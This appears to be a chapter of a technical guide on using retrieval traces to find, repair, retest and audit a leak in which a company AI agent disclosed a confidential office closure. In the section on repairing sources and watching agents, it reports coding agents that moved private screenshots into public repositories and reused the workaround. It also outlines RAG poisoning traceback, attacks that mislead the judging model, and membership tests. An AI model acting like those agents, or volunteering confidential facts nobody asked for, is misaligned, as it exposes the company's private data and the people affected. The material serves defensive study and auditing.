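A sentence the agent made up can also become a source. If the employee pastes it into team meeting notes that the company indexes, the agent can retrieve it for the next person who asks. The false claim of a closure then has a retrieval rate and a disclosure rate like any other indexed text, and a later trace will lead to a real document.

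## Removing the cause and checking that the leak has stopped

At a recurrence rate of 0.13, the agent will disclose the Leeds closure about once in every eight similar questions until somebody changes what it can retrieve or what it can say. Deleting HR-214, the quickest response, would not stop the leak because the MN-88 meeting notes contain a copy, and the personnel department still needs the plan. The right repair depends on which step went wrong, which the trace shows.

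| Fault | What the trace shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Permission too broad | The rule let the chunk through correctly, but it covers people who should not read the document | Restrict the document or its site |
| Old version still indexed | The version in the prompt is older than the current one | Re-index and remove the old entry |
| Failed filter | The chunk has a confidentiality label but still reached the prompt | Fix the filter and rerun the logged query |
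| Search too broad | The chunk scored low, or came from a site unrelated to the agent's job | Search fewer sites, lower k or set a minimum score |
| Model says more than the question needs | The reader may see the document, but the answer adds facts nobody asked for | Check answers before the agent sends them |

The Leeds run fits the first row because the site was open to all staff. The Copilot email fault was a failed filter, so customers could not have fixed it by correcting permissions. The last row partly applies to the Leeds answer, since the employee asked an open question and the model's answer included an office closure the employee hadn't asked about. But new instructions alone would be a weak fix, because telling agents to respect privacy lowered the leak rate by less than four percentage points in the AgentPrivArena tests.

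### What each repair leaves exposed

| Repair | What it stops | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the document | Searches that would return it | Copies, backups and memories |
| Changing permissions | Retrieval for everyone outside the group | Copies elsewhere; answers that group members' agents send to others |
| Redacting the passage | Disclosure of that passage from that document | Hints in the remaining text; copies; the file's edit history |
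| Re-indexing | Old versions and entries without a source | Anything still in the current documents |
| Fact substitution | Disclosure of text unrelated to the question | Any secret that is relevant to the question |
| Output filtering | Known facts in the final answer | Rewordings; messages between agents; logs |

The best repair for HR-214 is to restrict access to the personnel department's group. Reviewing a whole site takes time, so Microsoft advises administrators to contain the problem before they remove the excess access. Containment means hiding risky sites from Copilot, adding rules that keep sensitive content out of its answers, and confirming in the audit records that the content no longer comes up.

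Restricted Content Discovery hides a site from company-wide search and Copilot while administrators review its permissions. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* describes an exception for users who have recently interacted with the content. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that it was tightening the tool, but an administrator should still test it with the account of someone who recently opened the file. A stronger tool, Restricted Access Control, limits a site to a named set of users, regardless of its existing permissions. According to Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness*, these repairs may cause some employees to lose access that they relied on.

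A correct permission helps only if the search applies it. Many systems retrieve first and discard forbidden results afterwards in application code, where a bug can let text through. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated such bugs over 1,000 queries. Filtering in the application leaked text in two queries (0.2%) and filtering inside the database leaked in none, a difference too small to prove much. The stronger argument for filtering in the database is that later code can't leak a row it never receives.

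Filters that infer confidentiality from the text are weaker. Liu and colleagues cite one whose recall fell to 74.35% when users did not name the project they were asking about. The employee in the Leeds case did not name one either. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a second permission check just before text enters the prompt. This helps when the index keeps its own copy of the permissions, which may be hours out of date.

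Deleting a file does not always remove it from the index either. According to Microsoft's *Manage a data deletion detection policy*, an item deleted from a Cosmos DB database may stay in the search index unless somebody has set a policy for detecting deletions. Microsoft's guidance on deleting documents is to flag the source for deletion, run the indexer so that it removes the entry, and only then delete the source. Deleting the source first can leave an orphaned chunk in the index, which somebody has to remove by hand. If the personnel department deleted HR-214 before the indexer had removed its entry, the agent might go on quoting it.

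Marking an old version as invalid is not enough unless the system checks the mark. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) calls this a check of retrieval-time validity, meaning whether a record is still current when the agent reads it.

Redaction suits MN-88 because all but one sentence of the notes is useful to everyone. The team should cut the whole sentence, since removing only the date would still reveal the closure. It should then compute a new embedding for the chunk, because the old one still reflects the deleted words and would keep bringing up the notes for the same questions.

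Fact substitution leaves the documents unchanged and rewrites the retrieved chunks before the answering model receives them. *KFS-RAG* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a method in which a small model first drafts an answer. The method uses the draft to choose three phrases from the retrieved text, masks each in turn, and keeps the one that changes the draft's probability most when masked. A larger model then writes a short list of facts connected with that phrase, and the answering model receives only this list.

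Under attack, the share of chunks recovered fell from 70.8% to 21.0% on open-domain questions and from 43.5% to 16.4% on medical dialogues. Answers to simple questions were about as good as before, but on questions that combine several facts, their overlap with the reference answers fell from 0.59 to 0.47. When the researchers picked the phrase at random, recovery on open-domain questions was about the same, at 20.7%. The protection therefore came from shortening the text, and choosing the phrase well mattered for the quality of the answers.

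KFS-RAG would do little to stop the Leeds sentence from leaking. It keeps what is relevant to the query without considering who is asking, and the agent's query was "next quarter office changes and deadlines", so it would keep the closure. The tests also covered only single questions, so they don't measure how much an attacker could collect over a longer conversation.

An output filter that checks answers to anyone outside the personnel group for mentions of the closure is a good stopgap while the team looks for copies. It is quick to add, and it works whichever copy supplied the fact. But the filter needs a list of what is secret, and that list is another copy the team has to protect.

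### How copies defeat a repair

Deleting HR-214 alone would not stop the leak. Deleting MN-88 as well would move a third copy of the Leeds sentence up the ranking. This copy is in AR-5, an archived export of personnel files. The team has never seen AR-5 because it ranked twelfth for the logged query and the trace lists only ten results.

| State of the index | Rank of HR-214, chunk 12 | Rank of MN-88, chunk 3 | Rank of AR-5 |
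|---|---|---|---|
| On the day of the leak | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| After deleting HR-214 | Gone | 4 | 11 |
| After deleting both | Gone | Gone | 10 |

Only six chunks go into the prompt, so AR-5, at rank 10, would be left out for the employee's exact question. But ranks change with the wording, and an agent that can open files from its search results could load AR-5 anyway. Suppose the team reruns its forty prompts after the deletions and finds AR-5 in six of them. If the disclosure rate stays at 0.20, the recurrence rate falls from 0.13 to 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03. The agent is still leaking, and a check with ten questions would miss the leak about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰).

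Before repairing anything, the team should repeat the logged search and retrieve the top fifty or a hundred results. It should also search the text of the whole index for chunks that mention Leeds along with the date or the staff number.

### Searching until no source remains

Two tracing systems already search beyond the first ten results. Both look for poisoned texts, not leaked ones.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, presented RAGForensics, which repeats the search after every removal. It starts from a question and the bad answer that a user reported:

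1. Retrieve the top K texts for the question.
2. Show a language model the question, the bad answer and one text at a time, and ask whether the text pushes towards that answer, whether or not the answer is true.
3. Remove the texts that the model labels as responsible, and search again.
4. Stop when K texts have passed the check.

The researchers tested the method with K = 5 on three attacks and three question collections, with 50 bad answers for each combination. It classified 97.4% to 99.6% of texts correctly, missed at most 3.2% of the planted ones and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless ones. Its performance held when they planted 40 texts per question, eight times as many as one search returns. On the Leeds leak, with K = 10, the first search would bring up HR-214 and MN-88, the second AR-5, and the third should find nothing.

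RAGForensics depends on the judging model, which an attacker can mislead. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested RAGForensics on four attacks whose planted texts make the system refuse to answer. On two question collections, it missed 54% to 87% of those texts. After the researchers removed every text it flagged, the attacks still succeeded 55% to 97% of the time across five collections.

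The RAGOrigin system first decides how far down the ranking to look. It gives the model the chunks in blocks of K, one block at a time, and checks whether the bad answer comes back. It stops once half of the blocks it has tried fail to reproduce the answer. For the Leeds question with K = 10, suppose the model discloses the closure whenever it is given a copy. Ranks 1 to 10 reproduce the leak, and so do ranks 11 to 20, which contain AR-5. Ranks 21 to 30 and 31 to 40 do not, so the search stops with forty chunks to examine.

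RAGOrigin then gives each chunk u a responsibility score, the average of three measures:

RS(u) = [ ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u) ] / 3

ES is the similarity between the embeddings of the chunk and the question. SC is the average log-probability that a small language model gives to the words of the question after reading the chunk. GC is the average log-probability that the same model gives to the words of the bad answer after reading the chunk and the question. Because the three measures have different scales, the system standardises each one, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, before averaging them. It then clusters the chunks into two groups by score and treats the group with the higher average as responsible for the bad answer.

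Across nine attacks and five collections, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of harmless texts and missed at most 1% of planted ones. After the flagged texts were removed, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. A version that scored only the top K texts missed up to 80% of the planted ones, which is good evidence for searching beyond the top K. The researchers also tested ContextCite, the removal method from the causal tests, which classified only 64% to 76% of the texts correctly.

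These results probably overstate how well either system would trace a leak. An attacker writes a poisoned text to match one question and force one answer, so it scores high on all three of RAGOrigin's measures. The personnel department, by contrast, wrote HR-214 for its own managers. AR-5 matches the question poorly, so it might be put in the harmless group. The clustering step always produces two groups, so on its own it would flag some chunks even if none had caused the leak.

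RAGForensics adapts more easily because its question to the judging model also makes sense for true statements. The team should give the judge only the leaked sentence, or it would also flag chunks that support harmless parts of the answer. Automatic deletion is also too risky for a company's files, because some passages may be the only record of a contract. Losing 2.7% of the harmless passages hardly matters in a public question collection. The team should have a person confirm each match and decide whether to restrict, redact or delete it.

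### What outlives deletion

| Leftover | Can the agent still disclose it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Old embeddings in index files | Not through a normal search | Rebuild the index, or encrypt embeddings and destroy the key |
| Backups | Yes, after somebody restores one | Repeat the repair after every restore |
| Cached answers | Yes, without any search | Clear answers from runs that had a copy in the prompt |
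| Agent memories and summaries | Yes | Delete what those runs wrote, and anything derived from it |
| Logs and traces | Only if the agent can search them | Restrict access and shorten retention |

Many vector databases, the usual software for storing embeddings, mark a deleted entry as hidden but leave its embedding on disk. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) put 5,000 records into ChromaDB, one such database, and deleted 500. Ordinary queries returned none of the deleted records, but the researchers recovered all 500 from the index file.

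A model that turns embeddings back into text recovered 25.5% of people's names and 46.4% of locations from 98 Wikipedia biographies. It recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes, so the danger depends on how closely the text resembles the model's training data. An attacker also needs access to the raw files or a backup, which an employee asking the agent about next quarter does not have. The leftover embeddings are therefore a risk in a break-in but have almost no effect on the recurrence rate.

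Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Echoes*, claim that a deleted record continues to influence searches. In 270 trials on five databases, they found that no deleted record appeared in the top 40 results after deletion. They also measured how far the average embedding of the top five results moved after a deletion. In 53 of 54 comparisons, it moved further than it did after a similar record was deleted.

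This is weak evidence of a lasting trace. The target was the top result, so deleting it had to bring another result into the top five, while the comparison record was outside the top five. Rebuilding the whole index did not remove the effect, which fits the simpler explanation that the results changed because a document was missing. The replacement matters for a leak because the chunk that moves up may be AR-5.

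Memories are more dangerous because the agent reads them back. In one *Forget the Lineage* (2026) test, a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation, and deleting the original message left the memories that paraphrased it in place. The paper also found that mem0, a popular memory tool, copied the text of a deleted memory into its history table. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), some systems only lower the rank of old memories, so the right question can still bring them up. Cached outputs and saved procedures can also stay visible after their source is gone (*MEMOREPAIR*, 2026).

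The team can use the trace to list every run that had a copy of the sentence in its prompt, and treat whatever those runs wrote as suspect. *MemShift* (2026) cautions that a record of what a run read only approximates what depends on that content. The list will include memories unrelated to Leeds and miss one that came from an employee retelling the news. A text search of the memory store for the leaked facts should catch some of the missed memories.

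*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends testing deletion separately from task success, since an agent can complete its task while a deleted fact still shapes its answer. It also notes that some logs may need redaction or irreversible deletion. For the Leeds incident, the team should keep the restricted copy of the original run until the retest is over, because they need its logged prompt for comparison.

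### The retest

After the repair, the team writes 300 new paraphrases and runs each one once, with the same test account as before. The prompts have to be new because the repair is most likely to have worked on the old forty, which the team used to find the copies. The answer cache stays on this time so that the test can also catch leftover cached answers. The team also runs a few questions from a personnel manager's account. If the manager can no longer get the plan either, the repair may simply have broken the search.

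Suppose none of the 300 answers mentions the closure. If the true leak rate were p, the chance of 300 clean answers would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

When a test produces no leaks, dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives an approximate upper limit on the leak rate, at 95% confidence. For 300 clean answers, that limit is 1%. The repair has clearly reduced the leak rate, because 300 clean answers would be practically impossible at the old rate of 13%. But if the rate is now 1%, the chance of at least one leak over 50 prompts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. To bring that chance down to 5%, the team would need about 2,900 clean answers.

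The traces of the same 300 runs give stronger evidence than the answers. A clean answer can mean that no copy reached the prompt, or that one did and the model didn't mention it. At a disclosure rate of 0.20, when a copy does reach the prompt, the answer is still clean 80% of the time. If AR-5 got into 3 of the 300 prompts, all three answers would be clean about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Someone who checked only the answers would then conclude that the leak was fixed, but the traces would show AR-5 in three prompts.

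If the traces show no copy in any of the 300 prompts, the 1% upper bound applies to the retrieval rate. Multiplying it by the disclosure rate gives a recurrence rate of at most about 0.2% per prompt, or about a 9% chance of a leak over 50 prompts. This assumes that the disclosure rate has not changed, though a new answering model could raise it. Even if it rose to 1, the bound on the recurrence rate would be 1%, no worse than the bound from clean answers.

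The team should search the full text of each logged prompt for the leaked facts, because searching only for the identifiers HR-214 and MN-88 would miss AR-5. It also needs to confirm that the logging is complete, since Copilot's audit records have had gaps.

The team can check without sampling by listing every chunk, memory and cached answer that the test account can reach and searching them all for the closure. If none contains it, no wording of the question can retrieve it. However, the search may miss a paraphrase. The list also goes out of date as soon as somebody saves another copy, so the team should repeat the check on a schedule until the company announces the closure.

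### Repairing the sources or watching the agents

Michael Bargury of Zenity doubts that companies can stop leaks by cleaning up their files. He told Fortune that keeping sensitive data out of an agent's reach is "like playing a game of Whac-a-Mole", as reported in People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*. He advises companies to assume that agents will find the data, and to concentrate on detecting what they do with it and reacting fast, because, he told John, agents find and exploit loose permissions just as they find flaws in software. Zenity raised $125 million in August to sell this kind of monitoring.

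The Leeds incident gives him some support, since the team had to deal with three copies of one sentence and can't rule out a fourth. Some leaks also involve no fault in the permissions. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* describes coding agents that needed to attach images to proposed code changes in private repositories. Their command-line tool could not do that, so they put the images in public repositories and linked to them. At one company, agents saved the workaround as a reusable skill, and many of them then used it for every task. The agents had good reason to see the screenshots, so tighter reading permissions would not have helped. A ban on creating public repositories would have helped, but only if someone had foreseen the need for it.

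Microsoft instead favours correcting permissions, with a phased plan for reducing oversharing before and after a company deploys Copilot. Commercial interests aside, a corrected permission applies however a question is worded and whichever model the agent uses, and it also covers employees who browse the site without an agent. Monitoring works only if it can detect that the text is secret. HR-214 had no label and its site was open to everyone, so a monitor that checked the Leeds answer against the company's rules would have found no violation.

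Reacting fast also works better for some secrets than for others. If an agent exposes a password, the company can change it within minutes, but it can't make an employee forget reading that the Leeds office is closing.

Repairing the sources is the better choice for a leak the team has already traced, because the team knows what to look for and can test the result. Monitoring is more useful for leaks nobody has reported yet, and it can show where to start cleaning. Bruno Kurtic, whose company Bedrock Data sells such monitoring, said in Help Net Security's *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP* (2026) that the riskiest activity in early deployments often matched no existing policy. He said security teams can use this information to decide which policies to write first and which data to clean up. The Leeds team can use its existing traces in the same way, starting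 with any other content from that open site that has reached a prompt.

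## Using traces to audit a whole retrieval system

The Leeds investigation began because somebody reported a sentence. Most employees who get an answer they shouldn't have seen won't report it, and many won't notice. To find those leaks, a company has to audit the traces of ordinary runs.

### Grouping traces by source

When investigating a single incident, the team lists the sources in one run's prompt. It can audit the whole system by listing, for each source, every run that had it in the prompt and the person who asked. The pointer records are enough for this, so nobody has to read the employees' conversations.

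The auditor should group copies together, as when calculating the retrieval rate. The auditor should also count people as well as runs, because one retrieval for each of fifty employees is more serious than fifty retrievals for one employee.

Every retrieval of HR-214 would have passed a permissions check, so the document's owner has to name the intended audience. No company will do this for a million documents, but a company can start with the few hundred that most often reach people outside the owner's department.

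The table shows invented results for the month before the Leeds repair.

| Source | Runs with it in the prompt | People outside its audience who triggered them | Similar questions from outside the audience | Recurrence rate | Expected leaks a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook | 2,140 | 0 | 0 | Not applicable | 0 |
| Supplier contract C-19 | 330 | 140 | 600 | 0.01 | 6 |
| HR-214 and its copies | 118 | 92 | 200 | 0.087 | 17 |
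| Salary bands SB-3 | 64 | 51 | 90 | 0.30 | 27 |

The number of retrievals is a poor guide to the number of leaks. The handbook is retrieved most often because everyone asks about leave, but everyone is meant to read it. The contract is retrieved for more outsiders than any other source, but the agent rarely repeats it. The salary bands are retrieved least often but have the most expected leaks, because an employee who asks about pay tends to get the figures. Expected leaks don't measure harm, so somebody who knows the documents has to set the final order. For example, six people learning a supplier's prices might harm the company more than 27 people learning a salary band.

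Recurrence rates come from replays, so the team calculates them only for a shortlist of sources. Each source takes forty prompts and about 260 replays, as the Leeds sentence did, so twenty sources need about 6,000 runs. That is less than a day's traffic for an agent that answers 10,000 questions a day.

### Checking each retrieval against that day's permissions

Suppose an administrator restricts the HR-214 site on 10 December. An auditor who checks the 9 December run against the new permissions will report a failed filter, and engineers will look for a fault that doesn't exist. Checking against current permissions can also hide a real failure. If a filter let restricted files through in October and somebody opened the site to all staff in November, the October retrievals now look proper.

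The auditor should compare the groups and access rule in the trace with the document system's history of permission changes, because the index's copy of the permissions may have been out of date. Combined with the owner's answer about the audience, that history gives four possible findings.

| Permission in the document system at that time | Asker in the intended audience? | Finding |
|---|---|---|
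| Allowed | Yes | Proper retrieval |
| Allowed | No | Oversharing, as with HR-214 |
| Refused | No | Failed filter, or an out-of-date copy of the permissions |
| Refused | Yes | Same fault in the filter, and a permission that is too narrow |

### Random samples and planted documents

A random sample of answers covers whatever employees ask about, whereas grouping by source covers only documents whose audience somebody has specified. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen answers and find six that disclosed something to the wrong person. The estimated leak rate is 0.6%, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 1.3%. At 10,000 questions a day, that is about 60 leaks a day, with a range of 28 to 130.

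But a sample of that size would probably miss the Leeds closure. It leaks 17 times a month in 300,000 questions, so a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 6% chance of including one of those leaks. The company therefore needs both the sample, to estimate the overall rate, and the grouped traces, to find the documents responsible. Because reviewers read every secret in the sample, the company should use only a few reviewers and choose people it already trusts with such files.

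Neither method tests a filter on documents that nobody has asked about. To test those, the auditor plants harmless documents on several sites, restricts each to a test group, and asks about them from an account outside the group. If a planted document reaches the prompt, the filter has failed. The auditor also has to ask from an account inside the group. If that account can't retrieve the document either, the search isn't finding it, and the outside account's result doesn't show that the filter works.

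Planted documents would not have revealed the Leeds leak. The auditor sets their permissions correctly, so they can show whether the software obeys them but not whether a real file has the wrong permissions.

### What an auditor can conclude without the traces

An outside auditor, or a customer of a company that runs an agent, may see only the agent's answers. They can estimate the recurrence rate by asking many versions of a question and counting how often a known secret comes out, but they can't tell whether the search or the model caused the leak.

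An auditor can learn about a system's sources by running a membership test, which tries to establish whether the system holds a particular document. Arzanipour and colleagues define the test as a game. A challenger flips a fair coin to decide whether to pick a document from inside or outside the store. The tester submits a query, sees the answer and the document, and guesses whether the document came from the store. A system keeps membership private if no tester with realistic computing power can beat random guessing by more than a negligible margin.

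*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, describes several ways of playing this game. An early one hides words in the document and asks the system to fill them in. An auditor with a copy of HR-214 could ask the agent to complete "The Leeds support office will close on …, affecting … staff". If the agent supplied 28 February and 41, it would be unlikely to have guessed them.

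In other tests, the auditor asks the system about a document and measures how closely the answer resembles it. According to the survey, that similarity is not direct evidence that the document is in the system's database. A model can write something similar from general knowledge or from another document on the same subject. A better test also sends the query to a reference system, to estimate how similar the answer would be without the document. Tests become much stronger when the auditor can see the probabilities the model assigns to its words.

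Even a perfect membership test would be weak evidence about the Leeds leak. A positive result would show that the store held the text on the day of the test, but the company already knows that it holds its own redundancy plan. The result would not show that the agent retrieved the text for this employee on 9 December, and it could not distinguish HR-214 from the copy in MN-88. A negative result might mean only that the test account could not search the right site.

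Real tests also make mistakes, and these matter more outside the coin-flip game. Suppose a test flags 80% of the documents a store holds and wrongly flags 10% of the others. In the game, where half the documents are in the store, 89% of the flagged documents are actually there. If an auditor tests 1,000 documents and the store holds 20 of them, the test flags 16 correctly and 98 wrongly, so only 14% of the flagged documents are in the store.

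Membership tests are more useful for checking a deletion from outside the system. Tran and colleagues cite a demonstration in which Microsoft's Copilot exposed content from a supposedly deleted confidential document. If the agent could still complete the Leeds sentence after the repair, some copy would have survived. To defend against membership tests, Arzanipour and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each document's relevance score, so that the presence of any one document barely affects the answers. The noise would also weaken the deletion check, and an auditor could not repeat a logged search exactly unless the trace recorded the noise.

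Citations help because they name files. An auditor who sees an answer cite HR-214 has a strong lead, since a model is unlikely to invent the identifier of a real file. By counting citations, the auditor could build a rough version of the source table. It would miss some sources, because models can fail to cite documents that influenced them, and it would rarely include the version or the chunk. An auditor who can also switch retrieval off can try a method such as SMA to separate retrieved from memorised text, subject to the limits already described.

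With full traces and replay, the auditor can identify the version and chunk, check the permission, test whether that chunk caused the leak, and measure the retrieval and disclosure rates separately. But the auditor still can't tell which of two copies the model read, and has to assume the log is complete.

### Whether to trust the log

The department that runs an agent usually keeps its traces too. The department's administrators may be able to edit those traces, and they may be the people who left the site open. An auditor should therefore ask who can write to the trace store, who can delete from it, and whether anyone outside the department would notice a change.

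A hash chain makes changes visible. The software computes a hash of each record together with the hash of the one before it:

hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If somebody deletes the record of the Leeds run or alters its access rule, the next hash and all later ones no longer match. However, an administrator with full control could then recompute the whole chain. To guard against that, the system signs the latest hash and sends it every night to someone the administrators don't control, such as the auditor. A rewritten chain will not end in the hash that the auditor holds. RAND also lists digital signatures and comparison with other sources as ways to verify evidence.

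This leaves a gap of up to a day in which somebody could change a record before the hash goes out. Sending the hash every hour shortens the gap to at most an hour and adds very little overhead.

Hashes protect only records that exist, so the auditor needs an independent count to find missing ones. If the supplier bills for 50,000 model calls in a day and the trace store holds records of 49,200, then 800 calls have no record. Comparing the traces with the search engine's query log can narrow down which runs are affected. Neither comparison would have caught the Copilot fault of 2025, because Copilot wrote an entry but left the file out of it. Planting a document and checking that its name appeared in the trace would have caught it.

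The chain should cover pointers and keyed hashes, not the text itself. The company can then delete a logged prompt without breaking the chain, which matters for the duty to erase personal data.

### Legal duties and voluntary guidance

None of the rules below requires a retrieval trace by name. Leeds is in England, which has its own version of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, so we assume that the company also employs people in the EU.

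| Rule | Position in December 2026 | How a trace helps | How a trace causes difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26: logs of high-risk systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | It can serve as the log | Personal data stays in it for at least six months |
| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34: notice of data breaches | Applies now | It shows what leaked and to whom | The trace store can leak too |
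| GDPR, Article 17: erasure | Applies now | It shows which runs used a person's data | It may hold further copies |
| OWASP's guidance on language models | Voluntary | It shows whether access controls worked | Logged prompts contain the secrets |

The AI Act's logging rules cover only high-risk systems. A general office assistant is not normally high-risk, but an agent intended for deciding whom to dismiss is, because Annex III of the Act lists employment decisions as a high-risk use. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

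The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets a detailed minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the times of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it, so they resemble a retrieval trace. According to aai-institute's *Record Keeping*, the Act does not specify which data other systems must record. A company could probably satisfy Article 12 with a log that omits document versions, and still be unable to trace a leak.

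The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a company that uses a high-risk system to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless data protection law provides otherwise. Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the same minimum for suppliers. Microsoft's 180-day default for Copilot audit logs would fall just short, because six calendar months last 181 to 184 days. Deleting full prompts after three months is sensible for an ordinary assistant, but for a high-risk system it might also break the rule if the prompts are part of the automatic log.

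The GDPR already applies to every system that handles personal data. Its definition of a breach includes unauthorised disclosure caused by a security failure, as quoted in *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) from the EDPB, the board of European data protection regulators. The Leeds sentence names nobody. But if 41 people work in that office, it reveals that all of them are affected, so the company should probably treat it as personal data.

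A company must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk (*Article 33 Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*). Weekends count, so a company that learns of a leak on Wednesday afternoon has until Saturday afternoon.

With a trace, the team can realistically meet that deadline. Within hours, they can search it for every run that had the sentence in its prompt and every answer that disclosed it, and count the recipients. The replays take longer, but the GDPR lets a company provide information in phases. *Article 33*, as reproduced by Advisera, also requires the company to document the facts, effects and remedy of every breach so that the regulator can check compliance. The source finding, the list of recipients and the retest cover most of what it must document.

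If the risk to people is high, Article 34 also requires the company to tell them directly. For the Leeds leak, that would mean announcing the closure.

These deadlines may change. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced an agreed position on simplifying the rules (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Council would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require notice only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin (*Digital Rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament still has to agree its own position before the changes can become law, and EU leaders aim to finish by the end of 2027.

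Traces conflict with the law most over erasure. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can have their data deleted in certain cases, for example when the company no longer needs it. Suppose HR-214 lists the 41 staff by name, and one of them later leaves and has their entry deleted. Every logged prompt that contained the list still includes their name. The AI Act's six-month minimum doesn't justify keeping it, because data protection law takes precedence.

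Storing pointers instead of full prompts avoids most of the conflict, since the text stays in one place. If the company stores full prompts, it can search them for the name, delete the matches and record the date and reason in the hash chain. It may keep what it needs for legal claims. That could cover the Leeds run but is unlikely to cover every prompt from the past three months. Identifiers such as E-3307 are also personal data, so the table that links them to names needs its own deletion date.

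The Council's position would also clarify when data still counts as personal after names are replaced with codes. According to Lewis Silkin, the same records can be personal data for the company and its contractors but not for an independent recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. An independent auditor who receives only coded traces might therefore hold no personal data, while a monitoring service that processes the traces on the company's behalf would still hold personal data.

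The security non-profit OWASP ranked sensitive information disclosure second in its 2025 list of risks in applications built on language models. For this risk, it recommends strict access controls and limits on the data a model can reach. Elsewhere in the list, it recommends detailed retrieval logs that nobody can alter, which the hash chain helps to provide. Its 2026 list for agents covers the service-account problem under identity and privilege abuse. Keeping full prompts in an open trace store would defeat the purpose of this guidance, even if the chain protected them from changes.

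### Evidence for each traced leak

An audit report should contain the following for each leak:

- the disclosed text, the recipient, the channel and the time, with the name of the person who confirmed the intended audience
- the run number, and whether the run's record passed the hash check
- the document, version, chunk and character positions, with every known copy
- the access rule in the trace, the permission in the document system at that time, and the resulting fault
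- replay counts with all copies present, with each copy alone and with none, plus the control removal and the model version
- the checks that excluded memory, earlier turns, cached answers and the model's weights
- the retrieval, disclosure and recurrence rates, with the number of prompts and the interval
- everyone else whose runs disclosed the same content
- the repair, the number of new prompts in the retest, and how many of their traces contained a copy
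- when the company became aware of the leak, and whom it notified or why it did not
- gaps in the log, deleted evidence and tests that nobody could run
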